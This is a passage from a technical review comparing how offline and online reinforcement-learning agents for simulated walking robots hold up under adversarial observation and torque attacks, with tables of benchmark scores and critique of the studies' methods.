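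Online agents have gaps in their training data too. An attacker at ε = 0.05 can move each coordinate by up to 0.05 in either direction, a range of 0.1. If each of Walker2d's 17 normalised coordinates runs from −2 to 2, dividing them into intervals of that width gives 40¹⁷, or about 10²⁷, cells. A million transitions can fall in at most a million of these. A walking robot uses only a small part of this space, but most states near the ones it visits still go unrecorded. Zhang and colleagues trained their online Walker2d agents for two million steps, which is also too few to fill the gaps.

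The more plausible difference is where the data come from. When an online actor starts to behave badly in some region, it tends to enter that region and collect data there, which an offline actor cannot do. If this matters, an offline actor should be more sensitive to observation attacks than an online one with the same unattacked return and the same amount of data. Equal sensitivity would be strong evidence against this explanation.

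Smoothing has also helped other offline algorithms less than it helped CQL. When Yang and colleagues added it to IQL, robustness improved slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly changed on HalfCheetah. When they added it to EDAC on Walker2d, the agent did slightly better at attack budgets of 0.2 to 0.3 but significantly worse overall. They took most of the smoothing settings from their own algorithm, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the results suggest that a lack of smoothness in the networks is only part of why these agents are vulnerable.

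### Few examples of recovery

An attack does more damage if the agent cannot recover from its first mistake. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of stumbling at each step of a 1,000-step run, and every stumble ends in a fall, it completes about 37% of its runs. If it recovers from half its stumbles, it completes about 61%.

A dataset of expert runs may contain few stumbles and therefore few recoveries. Once an attack puts the robot off balance, an agent trained on such data must act in states the data barely covers. A poor action there can take the robot further from the data, even if the attacker stops. An online agent, by contrast, stumbles often early in training and learns from what follows.

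Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, provide indirect evidence. Their attack changes the torque at each joint and leaves the observations alone:

a′ᵢ = aᵢ(1 + δᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Offline agents trained with BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL were more vulnerable to altered torques than online agents, and their robustness depended on the dataset's coverage. The agents always received the true state, so false readings cannot explain their failures. The results suggest that offline agents have trouble handling unexpected movements, which an observation attack also causes. But altered torques and altered observations are different problems, and an agent may handle one better than the other.

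Ayabe and colleagues also trained agents on data collected with altered actions, but robustness did not improve significantly. This result may not rule out missing experience as the problem, since they argue that the data would also need to include actions suited to the disturbance. A conservative agent trained on a recording of the robot stumbling and falling sees an unusual state but has no good action to copy.

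Research without an attacker also suggests that offline agents struggle in unfamiliar states. According to Ayabe and colleagues, Park and colleagues argue that the main weakness of offline learning is how poorly the policy generalises to new states at deployment, not how it estimates values. Ayabe and colleagues also cite Mediratta and colleagues, who found that offline agents often do badly in new environments even after training on expert data. Neither result measures recovery from an attack.

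A more direct test would be to attack an agent for a few steps, stop, and count how often it returns to normal walking. If offline and online agents recovered equally often from the same off-balance states, a lack of recoveries in the dataset could not explain a difference between them. If the explanation is right, the offline disadvantage should also be smaller on HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the run, than on Walker2d.

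### No practice against an attacker

An online agent can train against an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposed alternating between training an attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against that fixed attacker. Each round requires new runs in the environment, which an offline agent cannot collect.

Such practice can make an agent much more robust, but it can also lower the agent's return when there is no attack. When Li and colleagues trained an agent against the strongest attacker they could find, its lowest return under attack on Walker2d rose from 336 to 1,270, or from 7% to 61% of its return without an attack. Its return without an attack fell from 4,662 to 2,095. They attribute this drop to training that gets stuck at robust but mediocre policies, because a strong attacker makes many of the paths to better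 policies unrewarding.

Simpler forms of training under attack can fail completely. Zhang and colleagues used a weak critic attack on a Walker2d agent during half of its training steps, and the trained agent's return was about −11 even without an attack. Access to the environment is therefore not enough to produce a robust agent.

Offline agents cannot practise against an attacker, so one defence is unavailable to them. But ordinary online agents do not practise against an attacker either, so the lack of practice does not explain why an ordinary offline agent would be more fragile than an ordinary online one.

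Recorded data may also allow some training against observation attacks. These attacks do not alter the environment, so a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) remains true if the actor receives a false observation ŝ instead of s. The algorithm can use such transitions to train the actor to choose a good action when it receives ŝ. But it cannot learn from the data what would have happened after an action that the behaviour policy never took.

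The 2025 method of Nakanishi and colleagues comes closer to this kind of practice. They note that alternating between training the agent and training the attacker doubles the number of interactions with the environment, so they derive the attacker's choices from the agent's own critic instead. Their agent still collects ordinary online experience, which can correct the critic. If a similar method worked equally well on a fixed dataset, the lack of practice in the environment would no longer convincingly explain why offline agents are fragile.

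### Caution about unfamiliar actions but not unfamiliar observations

Standard conservative methods such as TD3+BC and CQL apply their restrictions at recorded states. Neither directly controls what the actor does when it receives an observation missing from the data. The actor may therefore choose an action that was common elsewhere in the dataset but is wrong for the robot's true state.

Smoothing can introduce a further error. Suppose the dataset includes a robot leaning nearly as far as it can without falling, but none leaning further. Smoothing pulls the critic's estimate for a greater lean towards its estimate for the recorded one, so the critic overrates the greater lean if it leads to a fall. Yang and colleagues identify this risk, which may explain why smoothing made EDAC worse.

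Their own algorithm, RORL, combines smoothing with a penalty that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in altered states. They removed parts of it and tested the resulting agents on Walker2d's medium dataset. The numbers below are normalised scores averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3. Both targeted attacks used the gradient search.

| Penalty on unfamiliar actions | Random noise | Action-difference attack | Critic attack |
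|---|---|---|---|
| In altered states (full RORL) | 94.1 | 56.9 | 43.3 |
| In recorded states only | 74.1 | 44.1 | 26.9 |
| None | 68.4 | 37.6 | 22.0 |

The full algorithm scored an average of 71.2 across the study's five attacks, compared with 52.4 when the penalty applied only in recorded states and 45.2 when there was no penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that penalising unfamiliar actions only in recorded states is not enough.

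The table supports the explanation less strongly than these averages suggest. Random noise does little harm to agents of this type, so the first column is a rough guide to how well each one walks without an attack. The full algorithm already leads by 20 points in that column. Under the action-difference attack, the first two agents both keep about 60% of the scores they had under random noise. The full algorithm keeps a larger share only under the critic attack, 46% compared with 36%, and that comparison is imperfect because the strength of the attack depends on each agent's own critic.

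The penalty therefore seems to improve the agent in general and may also help it resist some attacks. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare agents that score similarly before the attack. If applying the penalty in altered states still made no difference to the share of their score that agents keep under attack, conservative training's failure to cover unfamiliar observations would be a poor explanation for their fragility. Yang and colleagues left the penalty out on HalfCheetah because their ten critics already made the agent cautious enough, so the problem may not arise in every task.

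### How conservatism can also protect

Conservatism might also make an agent less sensitive to small changes in its observations. An actor that only maximises the critic's estimate can change its action abruptly when two actions have almost equal estimates. Suppose the critic rates actions −1 and +1 at 50.1 and 50.0 for one observation, and at 50.0 and 50.1 for a slightly different one. The best action jumps from −1 to +1, although the choice hardly affects the estimated return. If the behaviour policy always chose −1 in such states, training the actor to imitate it would favour −1 in both cases.

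This protection depends on the behaviour policy being consistent. A dataset that mixes two controllers may contain both actions for nearly identical states, and an imitator could then switch between them or choose an action in between. A consistent policy can also be narrow, though, and leave few examples of recovery in the data. Staying close to the data could then reduce the effect of a single false observation but make it harder to recover from a larger disturbance. An agent trained on expert data might do well under small attack budgets and fail suddenly under larger ones.

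Ensembles may also offer some protection. If ten critics share the same correct response to a change in the observation but have independent errors of equal size, averaging them cuts the error to about a third (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). An actor trained on that average would have fewer peaks caused by error in the value estimates to follow. However, SAC-N trains its actor on the lowest estimate, which can switch from one critic to another between neighbouring observations, so the benefit of averaging does not carry over directly.

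Yang and colleagues found some support for ensembles when they varied the number of critics in RORL on Walker2d. Agents with six, eight and ten critics performed similarly without an attack, but the agent with ten did considerably better as the attack budget grew. Since the agents started from similar returns, this comparison is more informative than the one in the table.

But an ensemble does not guarantee that an agent will be robust, or even that it will learn the task. On Walker2d's medium dataset, SAC-N with ten critics had an average score of 46.7 without an attack, with a standard deviation of 45.3 across four training runs, so its low scores under attack partly reflect failed training. On Hopper, it scored 0.8 without an attack and averaged 1.36 across attack budgets under the strongest critic attack. Dividing the score under attack by the score without one would suggest that it retained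 more than 100% of its performance, even though it had barely learned to move.

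## What the attacks do to simulated walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues attacked undefended agents trained with TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ. They used three D4RL datasets (expert, medium-expert and medium-replay) and trained five agents per setting from different random seeds. The attack budget was 0.05, and the targeted attacks used five gradient steps to search for the false observation. They tested the attacks on Walker2d for all three algorithms, and also on Hopper and HalfCheetah for TD3+BC.

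The study summarises many runs with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half, which limits the effect of a few failed or lucky runs. For TD3+BC, across all three robots and all three datasets, the results were as follows (1 is the level of an expert policy):

| Attack | Score | Share of unattacked score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 82% |
| Action-difference | 0.53 | 61% |
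| Critic attack, agent's own critic | 0.37 | 43% |
| Critic attack, newly fitted critic | 0.32 | 37% |

An error of at most a twentieth of a unit per coordinate cut these agents' scores by more than half when the attacker had a critic to guide the search. The ranking of the attacks changes with the algorithm, the robot and the dataset, although it looks orderly here.

### Three algorithms on Walker2d

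The Walker2d scores below combine the three datasets and are on the usual scale, where 100 is the expert level.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Own critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

Random noise lowered each algorithm's score by no more than about 2%, so all three would have passed a test that used only noise. Which algorithm was the most fragile depended on the targeted attack. When the attacker used the agent's own critic, CQL kept the largest share of its score, at 66%, compared with 59% for TD3+BC and 34% for BCQ. But CQL kept the smallest share, 25%, when the attacker fitted a new critic. In the worst case for each algorithm, TD3+BC kept 59%, BCQ 32% and CQL 25%.

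That ranking is uncertain because the CQL agents walked poorly even before the attacks. Yang and colleagues list CQL at 76.8 on Walker2d's medium-replay data, 109.1 on medium-expert and 109.3 on expert, so a combined score of 55.8 is far below what the algorithm can reach. A badly trained agent may be fragile for reasons unrelated to CQL's conservatism. The interquartile mean also drops the three or four lowest and the three or four highest of the fifteen runs. Since the three datasets produce very different scores, the dropped runs are mostly medium-replay and expert ones, and the table may therefore describe the medium-expert agents better than the other two groups.

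### Falling over and slowing down

Nguyen and colleagues also give the TD3+BC results for each robot and dataset. These are ordinary averages over five agents.

| Robot and dataset | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Own critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 104.7 | 105.4 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 79.1 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
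| Walker2d, medium-replay | 22.4 | 21.6 | 24.3 | 19.9 | 15.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 112.3 | 111.8 | 98.1 | 79.3 | 102.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.8 | 110.3 | 92.4 | 24.9 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 32.0 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 102.7 | 62.4 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.9 | 60.1 | 32.2 | 40.2 | 23.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 43.2 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 29.2 | 22.2 |

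Random noise barely affected Hopper and Walker2d, but it cut HalfCheetah's score by more than a third on the expert and medium-expert data. The rules for ending a run probably explain much of this. The simulator stops Hopper and Walker2d once the torso drops too low or tips too far. Until then, a robot that wobbles but keeps moving earns nearly its normal reward, so noise too weak to topple it barely lowers its score. A Hopper agent that hops normally and falls at step 220 of a 1,000-step run ends with about 22% of its usual return, the share that the medium-expert agents kept under the critic attack.

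HalfCheetah's run continues to the last step even if the robot stumbles or lands on its back, so its score falls in proportion to the speed it loses. A score of 60.1 corresponds to a return of about 7,200, compared with 11,100 without noise. The robot may have run at two-thirds speed throughout, or it may have run well in some runs and lain on its back in others. The average doesn't show which. Early termination cannot fully explain why offline agents do badly under attack, because HalfCheetah, which never has to stop early, lost the most to both noise and the action-difference attack.

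On HalfCheetah's two better datasets, the action-difference attack did more damage than the critic attack that used the agent's own critic. On Hopper and Walker2d, it was the weakest targeted attack in five of the six cases. Almost any large, repeated torque error might slow HalfCheetah down, so an attacker may not need to know which errors are worst. Making Hopper fall may require an error in the right direction at the right moment, which a critic can help find.

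The dataset can matter as much as the robot. Hopper agents scored about 112 without an attack whether they learned from expert or medium-expert data. Under the critic attack, the expert-trained agents scored 79.3 and the medium-expert agents 24.9. This may be because medium-expert data mix two controllers, so a small false reading can switch the actor from one controller's action to the other's. Alternatively, a critic trained only on expert runs has seen few bad actions and may guide the attacker poorly. Attacking with the newly fitted critic partly tests these explanations, because that critic does not depend on the offline data. The expert-trained agents again scored higher, at 102.4 compared with 54.2. This favours the first explanation, though the medium-expert agents' scores varied greatly in that test.

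The pattern is weaker on the other two robots. Averaged over all three, the medium-expert agents kept 39% of their score under the critic attack, compared with 60% for expert and 65% for medium-replay. Hopper accounts for most of the gap between expert and medium-expert, and on HalfCheetah those two datasets gave almost the same result under every attack.

Agents trained on worse data sometimes scored higher under attack than agents trained on better data. HalfCheetah agents trained on medium-replay data scored 43.2 without an attack, less than half the score of the expert-trained agents. Under the action-difference attack, they scored 37.6, while the expert-trained agents scored 32.5.

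### A doubtful set of medium-replay scores

The medium-replay rows for Walker2d and Hopper need caution. The unattacked Walker2d score of 22.4 is very low for TD3+BC. On data of the same name, Yang and colleagues report 76.8 for CQL and 20.3 for imitation of the recorded actions. In a separate study, *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) measured 84.7 for TD3+BC itself. Hopper has a similar gap, 32.0 compared with 80.9, but the HalfCheetah scores are close, at 43.2 and 45.2.

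The most likely explanation is that the two papers used different releases of the datasets. Yang and colleagues used version 2 of D4RL. Nguyen and colleagues give no version number, but they may have used the original release, which had an unusually small medium-replay set for Walker2d. They may also have trained their agents for too few steps (500,000), although the same training produced good agents on the expert data.

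Whatever the cause, these agents already scored so low that an attack could not reduce their scores much. The action-difference attack appeared to raise the Walker2d score from 22.4 to 24.3, a change well within the variation between agents. This result is not evidence of robustness. Yang and Xu trained better agents on a dataset of the same name, and those agents' scores collapsed under a larger version of the same attack.

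### Larger errors, and a policy based on diffusion

To test a method for recovering the true state, Yang and Xu first measured five offline algorithms without it. Four of them, BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and Diffusion QL, have no built-in defence. Diffusion QL produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in several steps, much as an image generator produces a picture. It uses this process to keep its policy close to the behaviour policy.

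The tests apply errors to unnormalised observations, so their budgets are not on the same scale as those of Yang and colleagues. The attacker draws 20 false observations from the permitted set and keeps the one that is most harmful by its own measure. The table below gives the score without an attack and then under the action-difference attack.

| Robot and dataset | Budget (raw) | BCQ | CQL | TD3+BC | Diffusion QL |
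|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 96.9 → 3.6 | 93.0 → 12.4 | 95.8 → 4.7 | 92.9 → 4.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 41.6 → 19.2 | 47.0 → 29.0 | 45.2 → 27.1 | 47.7 → 22.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 88.4 → 31.1 | 109.1 → 22.6 | 108.9 → 27.2 | 104.9 → 36.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 78.7 → 5.1 | 96.9 → 32.1 | 80.9 → 6.1 | 95.7 → 9.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 111.6 → 50.5 | 108.8 → 64.1 | 110.7 → 19.9 | 109.6 → 36.6 |
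| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 50.6 → 6.6 | 79.9 → 19.7 | 84.7 → 8.8 | 93.1 → 7.2 |

Every algorithm lost a large part of its score in every row. Diffusion QL did better than TD3+BC in three rows and worse in three, so its more elaborate action generation gave no consistent protection. CQL had the highest score under attack in five of the six rows. That conflicts with the Walker2d results of Nguyen and colleagues, in which the action-difference attack lowered CQL's score by 23% and TD3+BC's by only 5%. The two studies differ in their budgets, their search methods and the quality of their trained agents, so it is not yet known which of these algorithms is the most robust.

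The clearest comparison between noise and a deliberate attack comes from Walker2d's expert data. TD3+BC scored 106.1 with uniform noise of up to 0.10 per coordinate, almost as much as without noise, but only 19.9 when an attacker with the same limit picked the worst of 20 random draws. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, which often exceeds that limit, lowered the score to 72.9.

The critic attack did less damage than the action-difference attack in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and row, and in seven of the 24 it did less damage than even uniform noise. CQL on Hopper's medium-replay data, for instance, scored 66.3 under noise and 84.6 under the critic attack. In those seven cases, the critic was a poor guide to which false observations would do harm. The formula may be partly responsible, since Yang and Xu give the false observation to both the actor and the critic,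 the version that Zhang and colleagues had corrected in 2020. Errors in the offline critics may account for the rest.

These tests also give evidence on whether narrow data make an agent fragile. Because the errors are in raw units, agents trained on different datasets face the same physical disturbance. On HalfCheetah without noise, agents trained on expert data scored about twice as high as those trained on medium-replay data. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.10, the four algorithms scored between 3.3 and 7.4 after training on expert data and between 20.6 and 35.6 after training on medium-replay data. This is consistent with expert runs containing too few examples of recovery, although a faster robot might also be harder to steer with bad readings.

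The results for Walker2d are less clear. TD3+BC trained on expert data fell from 110.7 to 72.9 at a noise level of 0.10 and to 9.2 at 0.15. When trained on medium-replay data, it fell from 84.7 to 40.7 and then to 16.5 at the same noise levels. The expert-trained agent did better at first and then failed abruptly, and BCQ and Diffusion QL showed the same pattern. CQL did not collapse this way, and when trained on expert data it still scored 78.9 at the highest noise level.

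### A stronger search against an ensemble

An attacker limited to twenty random draws is weak. To measure how much the search matters, Yang and colleagues attacked EDAC, which relies on disagreement among its critics (ten in this case) and has no smoothing. They trained it on the medium datasets and averaged its score over budgets from 0 to 0.3, this time on normalised observations.

| Attack on EDAC | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
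|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 59.2 | 95.1 | 72.2 |
| Action-difference, best of 50 draws | 44.5 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Action-difference, gradient search | 33.0 | 37.2 | 45.5 |
| Critic, best of 50 draws | 38.1 | 62.1 | 38.3 |
| Critic, gradient search | 25.0 | 35.9 | 23.7 |

On Walker2d, switching from 50 draws to a gradient search nearly halved the score under the action-difference attack, with the same agent and the same budgets. On Hopper, the 50 draws did hardly more damage than noise, but the gradient search lowered the score by another 24 points. The low scores that Yang and Xu obtained with 20 draws are therefore probably still too favourable to the agents.

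An average over budgets also doesn't show at which budgets the agent fails. Yang and colleagues calculated a second average that gives more weight to larger budgets. This lowered EDAC's Walker2d score under the gradient-based critic attack from 35.9 to 18.8, so most of the first figure must come from the smallest budgets. On HalfCheetah, SAC-N with ten critics scored within two points of EDAC under each attack. SAC-N failed to train on the other two robots, so it can't be compared with EDAC there.

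EDAC's critics also seem to have protected it from some of the harm. Yang and colleagues repeated the sampled critic attack on Walker2d, swapping the critics of EDAC and their own algorithm, RORL. When the attacks on both agents used the same critics, the gap between the agents at the largest budget grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points. The researchers suspect that EDAC's value estimates are not smooth enough to guide an attacker well.

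### Attacks on IQL, with and without its network

*Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports scores for several algorithms trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, with and without added synthetic transitions. Without them, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 roughly halved the scores. TD3+BC fell from 90.8 to 42.2, IQL from 86.8 to 42.0, and ANQ, a newer algorithm with four critics, from 93.4 to 41.3. MOBILE, which also learns a model of the environment from the data, had the highest score without noise, 108.2, but generally did worse than the others under noise. Gao and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned model that carry over into the policy.

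The next attacks targeted IQL, with a limit of only 0.025 per coordinate. They used three gradient methods: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step; its iterated form (I-FGSM); and projected gradient descent (PGD). In one set of tests, the attacker computed the false observations on the victim's own network. In the other, the attacker used a substitute, an IQL agent trained on HalfCheetah's medium data.

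| Attack on IQL (86.8 without attack) | Victim's own network | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.3 | 42.5 |
| PGD, 15 steps | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| I-FGSM, 15 steps | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| PGD, 30 steps | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| I-FGSM, 30 steps | 3.8 | 3.9 |

A score of 3.8 corresponds to a return of about 190, compared with roughly 10,500 without an attack. The robot barely moved forward, even though the largest error the attack introduced was half the standard deviation of the noise that left it with a score of 42.0.

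The substitute's results matter more for security. With 30 steps of I-FGSM, attacks computed on the substitute did as much damage as those computed on the victim's own network. The survey by Wu and colleagues had found that attacks transfer between game-playing agents trained online, and here they transferred between two offline agents. The substitute was also trained only on medium runs, the kind that make up half of the victim's data, so an attacker who obtained half of the training records might not need access to the victim's networks. But the test covered only one robot, and the victim and the substitute were both IQL agents. An attacker who guessed the wrong algorithm might do much less damage.

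The differences between the methods are harder to explain. PGD and I-FGSM both take repeated gradient steps within the same limit, but one left the agent with a score of 50.2 and the other with 6.2. Gao and colleagues do not explain the gap. The single-step attack did more damage when it used the substitute network than when it used the victim's own, the opposite of what one would expect. Starting that attack from a random point near the true observation, instead of from the observation itself, lowered the score with the victim's own network from 68.3 to 45.1, which suggests that the gradient at the true observation was a poor guide. A tester who had only run the attack from the true observation would have thought the agent fairly robust.

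### Limits of the simulated tests

The budgets are not comparable between studies. Three of them tested TD3+BC on HalfCheetah with normal noise whose standard deviation was nominally the same, 0.05:

| Study | Dataset | No noise | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | expert | 102.7 | 62.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | medium-expert | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | medium-expert | 90.8 | 42.2 |
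| Yang and Xu | expert | 95.8 | 7.3 |

On expert data, the agent lost 39% of its score in one study and 92% in another. An obvious possible cause is a difference in units, since a raw error of 0.05 can be several times larger than 0.05 standard deviations for a joint angle and several times smaller for a joint speed. Yang and Xu state that they used raw observations, but the other two groups do not specify their units when they describe the tests, which makes their scores under "ε = 0.05" hard to interpret.

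Each setting usually has only four or five trained agents. The Hopper agents trained on medium-expert data scored an average of 54.2 under the newly fitted critic, with a standard deviation of 44.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −1 to 109, or nearly everything from total failure to no effect. The same agents' drop to 24.9 under their own critic is much better established, with a standard deviation of 9.6. Yang and Xu averaged over five checkpoints (saved copies of an agent), with 20 runs each. Checkpoints from the same training can resemble one another more than agents trained from scratch, so the spread between them may understate the uncertainty.

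The attackers in all four studies were also weaker than they could have been. They took between one and 30 gradient steps, or drew 20 to 50 samples, and judged each false observation by its immediate effect on the action or the action's estimated value. None was trained by reinforcement learning, the method used to make online agents walk backwards. Nobody knows how much lower the strongest possible attacker could push these agents' scores.

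Hopper's observations contain 11 numbers and Walker2d's contain 17, while a grey camera image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056. If every input had the same weight, an attack would have about 7 times the effect of random noise with 17 inputs and about 145 times with such an image. Scores from these two robots therefore cannot predict how well an agent trained on recorded video would withstand an attack.

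Finally, the simulator measures lost reward, which is a poor proxy for harm. Hopper loses the same reward whether it sinks gently or crashes at full speed, and the score doesn't account for broken joints or injured bystanders. All three bodies move in a plane and cannot fall sideways. The recordings come from other simulated agents with exact sensors and no missing values, whereas hospital records or logs from a real machine would contain errors. A real robot may also have backup sensors or an emergency stop that could defeat an attack that succeeds in MuJoCo.

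## Are offline agents more fragile than online ones?

Offline agents can score poorly under attack. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, measured a fall from 0.87 to 0.32. But online agents can also fail badly, so these scores alone don't show that training on a fixed dataset makes an agent more fragile. Testing that would require attacking both kinds of agent in the same way.

### What a fair test needs

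A fair test would compare offline and online agents on the same robot, with networks of the same size and the same attacker and attack budget ε. It would also use the same standard deviations for both agents, because the physical size of ε depends on the data used for normalisation.

The same attack formula can also produce a weaker attack against one agent than the other, for example when a critic attack relies on a poor offline critic. Training a separate attacker against each agent for the same number of steps would avoid this.

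Comparisons of fragility also depend on how well each agent performs without an attack. Suppose an attack lowers one agent's score from 100 to 50 and another's from 60 to 40. The first agent loses more points and keeps a smaller share of its score, but still scores higher under attack. Researchers should compare agents that start from similar scores, or at least report each agent's scores with and without the attack.

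D4RL also makes it possible to match the training data. An offline agent trained on D4RL's medium-replay dataset would learn from the same transitions as the SAC agent that produced them, so data coverage could not explain a difference in their robustness.

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that tests offline and online agents under the same observation attack. In the closest direct comparison, released in December 2024 and revised in 2025, Ayabe and colleagues altered the agents' actions rather than their observations.

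### A comparison with altered torques

The attack multiplies the torque at each joint by 1 + δ, which resembles a fault in the robot's motors. Each joint has its own δ, which stays fixed for the whole run. On Hopper, which has three joints, δ = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) would reduce the torque at the first joint by 30% and increase it at the second and third by 20% and 10%.

Ayabe and colleagues searched for the most harmful δ with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by trial and error. It starts from random candidates and builds new ones from

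new candidate = best candidate + F × (candidate 1 − candidate 2)

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the best candidate is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the difference between two others is (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) and F is 0.8, the result is (−0.22, 0.04, 0.34). The program mixes some of these values with those of an existing candidate and clips any that exceed the limit, so 0.34 becomes 0.30 on Hopper. It then runs the robot with the new candidate and keeps it if the average return is no higher than with the old one.

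The search ran for 30 generations, with 45 candidates for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. The limit on δ was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. The search uses only the returns of complete runs, so an inaccurate offline critic cannot weaken it.

The offline agents used BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, and the online agents used PPO, SAC and TD3. Each result is an average over 1,000 trials. The table below shows the average across the three algorithms in each group, and the last column is the return under attack divided by the return without an attack.

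| Robot | Training | No attack | Random δ | Attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium-expert | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |
| Ant | Offline, expert | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | below 0 |
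| Ant | Offline, medium-expert | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 | 34% |
| Ant | Offline, medium | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| Hopper | Offline, expert | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | Offline, medium-expert | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 | 20% |
| Hopper | Offline, medium | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |

Two of the Hopper averages differ from the published ones. For medium-expert data, the paper reports averages of 1,262 under random δ and 700 under attack, but the results it gives for the three algorithms average 1,359 and 462.

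Offline agents trained on expert data did far worse under attack than the online agents on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, both groups failed almost completely, keeping about 15% of their return. Offline agents trained on medium data kept about the same share of their return as the online agents on HalfCheetah and a larger share on Ant and Hopper. On Ant and Hopper, their returns under attack were also higher than those of the online agents, although their returns before the attack were lower.

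### Is the offline setting itself the cause?

Agents trained on medium data are no more fragile than online agents, even though they too never interact with the environment. This contradicts Ayabe and colleagues' conclusion that the vulnerability "stems primarily from the offline setting itself".

Results varied widely between algorithms in the same group. On HalfCheetah, PPO kept 88% of its return, TD3 52% and SAC 37%. The PPO agents also had much smaller networks, with 64 units per layer compared with 256 for the other two, so part of the online group's advantage may not come from online training. TD3 and TD3+BC are easier to compare fairly, because TD3+BC is TD3 with an imitation term added, and in this study both use the same network size, learning rate and batch size.

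| Robot | TD3, online | TD3+BC, expert | TD3+BC, medium-expert | TD3+BC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,076 → 3,713 | 11,713 → 1,227 | 11,729 → 2,273 | 5,739 → 3,568 |
| Ant | 5,154 → 685 | 4,715 → −1,209 | 4,588 → 1,837 | 4,194 → 1,206 |
| Hopper | 3,439 → 487 | 3,597 → 424 | 3,059 → 500 | 1,969 → 741 |

On Ant, TD3+BC trained on medium-expert data scored 11% lower than TD3 without an attack, but more than 2.5 times as high under attack. On HalfCheetah, the agent trained on medium data scored within 4% of TD3 under attack. An offline agent can therefore match or beat a similar online agent, at least under this attack.

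Ayabe and colleagues also offer the narrower explanation that expert data cover too few states and actions. This fits the Ant results well. Without an attack, the offline Ant agents had similar returns whichever dataset they were trained on, but under attack only the expert-trained agents' returns fell below zero.

Coverage does not fully explain the differences in fragility, however. Medium-expert data include the medium data, so their coverage cannot be narrower than that of the medium data alone. Yet on HalfCheetah, medium-expert agents kept 19% of their return under attack, while medium agents kept 59%. When the recorded states and actions were grouped into 100 clusters, medium data were spread more evenly than expert data on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper the two were nearly identical, but medium-trained agents still kept more than twice the share of their return that expert-trained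 agents did.

The robot's gait may explain some of the rest. Without an attack, expert-trained HalfCheetah agents earned about 50% more reward than the online agents, largely by running faster, and a fast gait may be easier to upset. The attack also multiplies the torque, so a δ of 0.3 changes a torque of 0.8 by 0.24 but a torque of 0.4 by only 0.12. An agent that uses gentler torques therefore faces smaller errors, which could add to the effect.

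The limits on δ may also have favoured the online agents. The researchers chose them from tests on offline agents, relying mainly on the results for expert-trained ones. They set Ant's limit at 0.5, where the expert-trained agents' returns had fallen below zero. At 0.3, the same agents still earned 1,689 under attack, or 38% of their normal return. There are no results for online agents at 0.3, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

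Training on altered actions did not make the agents clearly more robust, but this is weak evidence about whether training on accurate recordings of attacked runs would help. The researchers changed the actions in the expert datasets but kept the original rewards and next states, so the data showed the wrong results for the altered actions. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on data containing the attacker's errors had an average score of only 857 even without an attack.

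The results support only the narrower claim that agents trained solely on expert recordings were more fragile than online agents on two of the three robots. Online training gathers varied experience automatically, while an offline agent depends on whatever somebody recorded. This is a disadvantage for a hospital or factory whose records contain only competent behaviour. Recording more varied behaviour might reduce the fragility without online training, though it would probably also reduce normal performance.

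### What could carry over to false observations

A false observation makes the actor choose a wrong action, which then disturbs the robot. The torque attack tests only how the agent copes with the wrong action.

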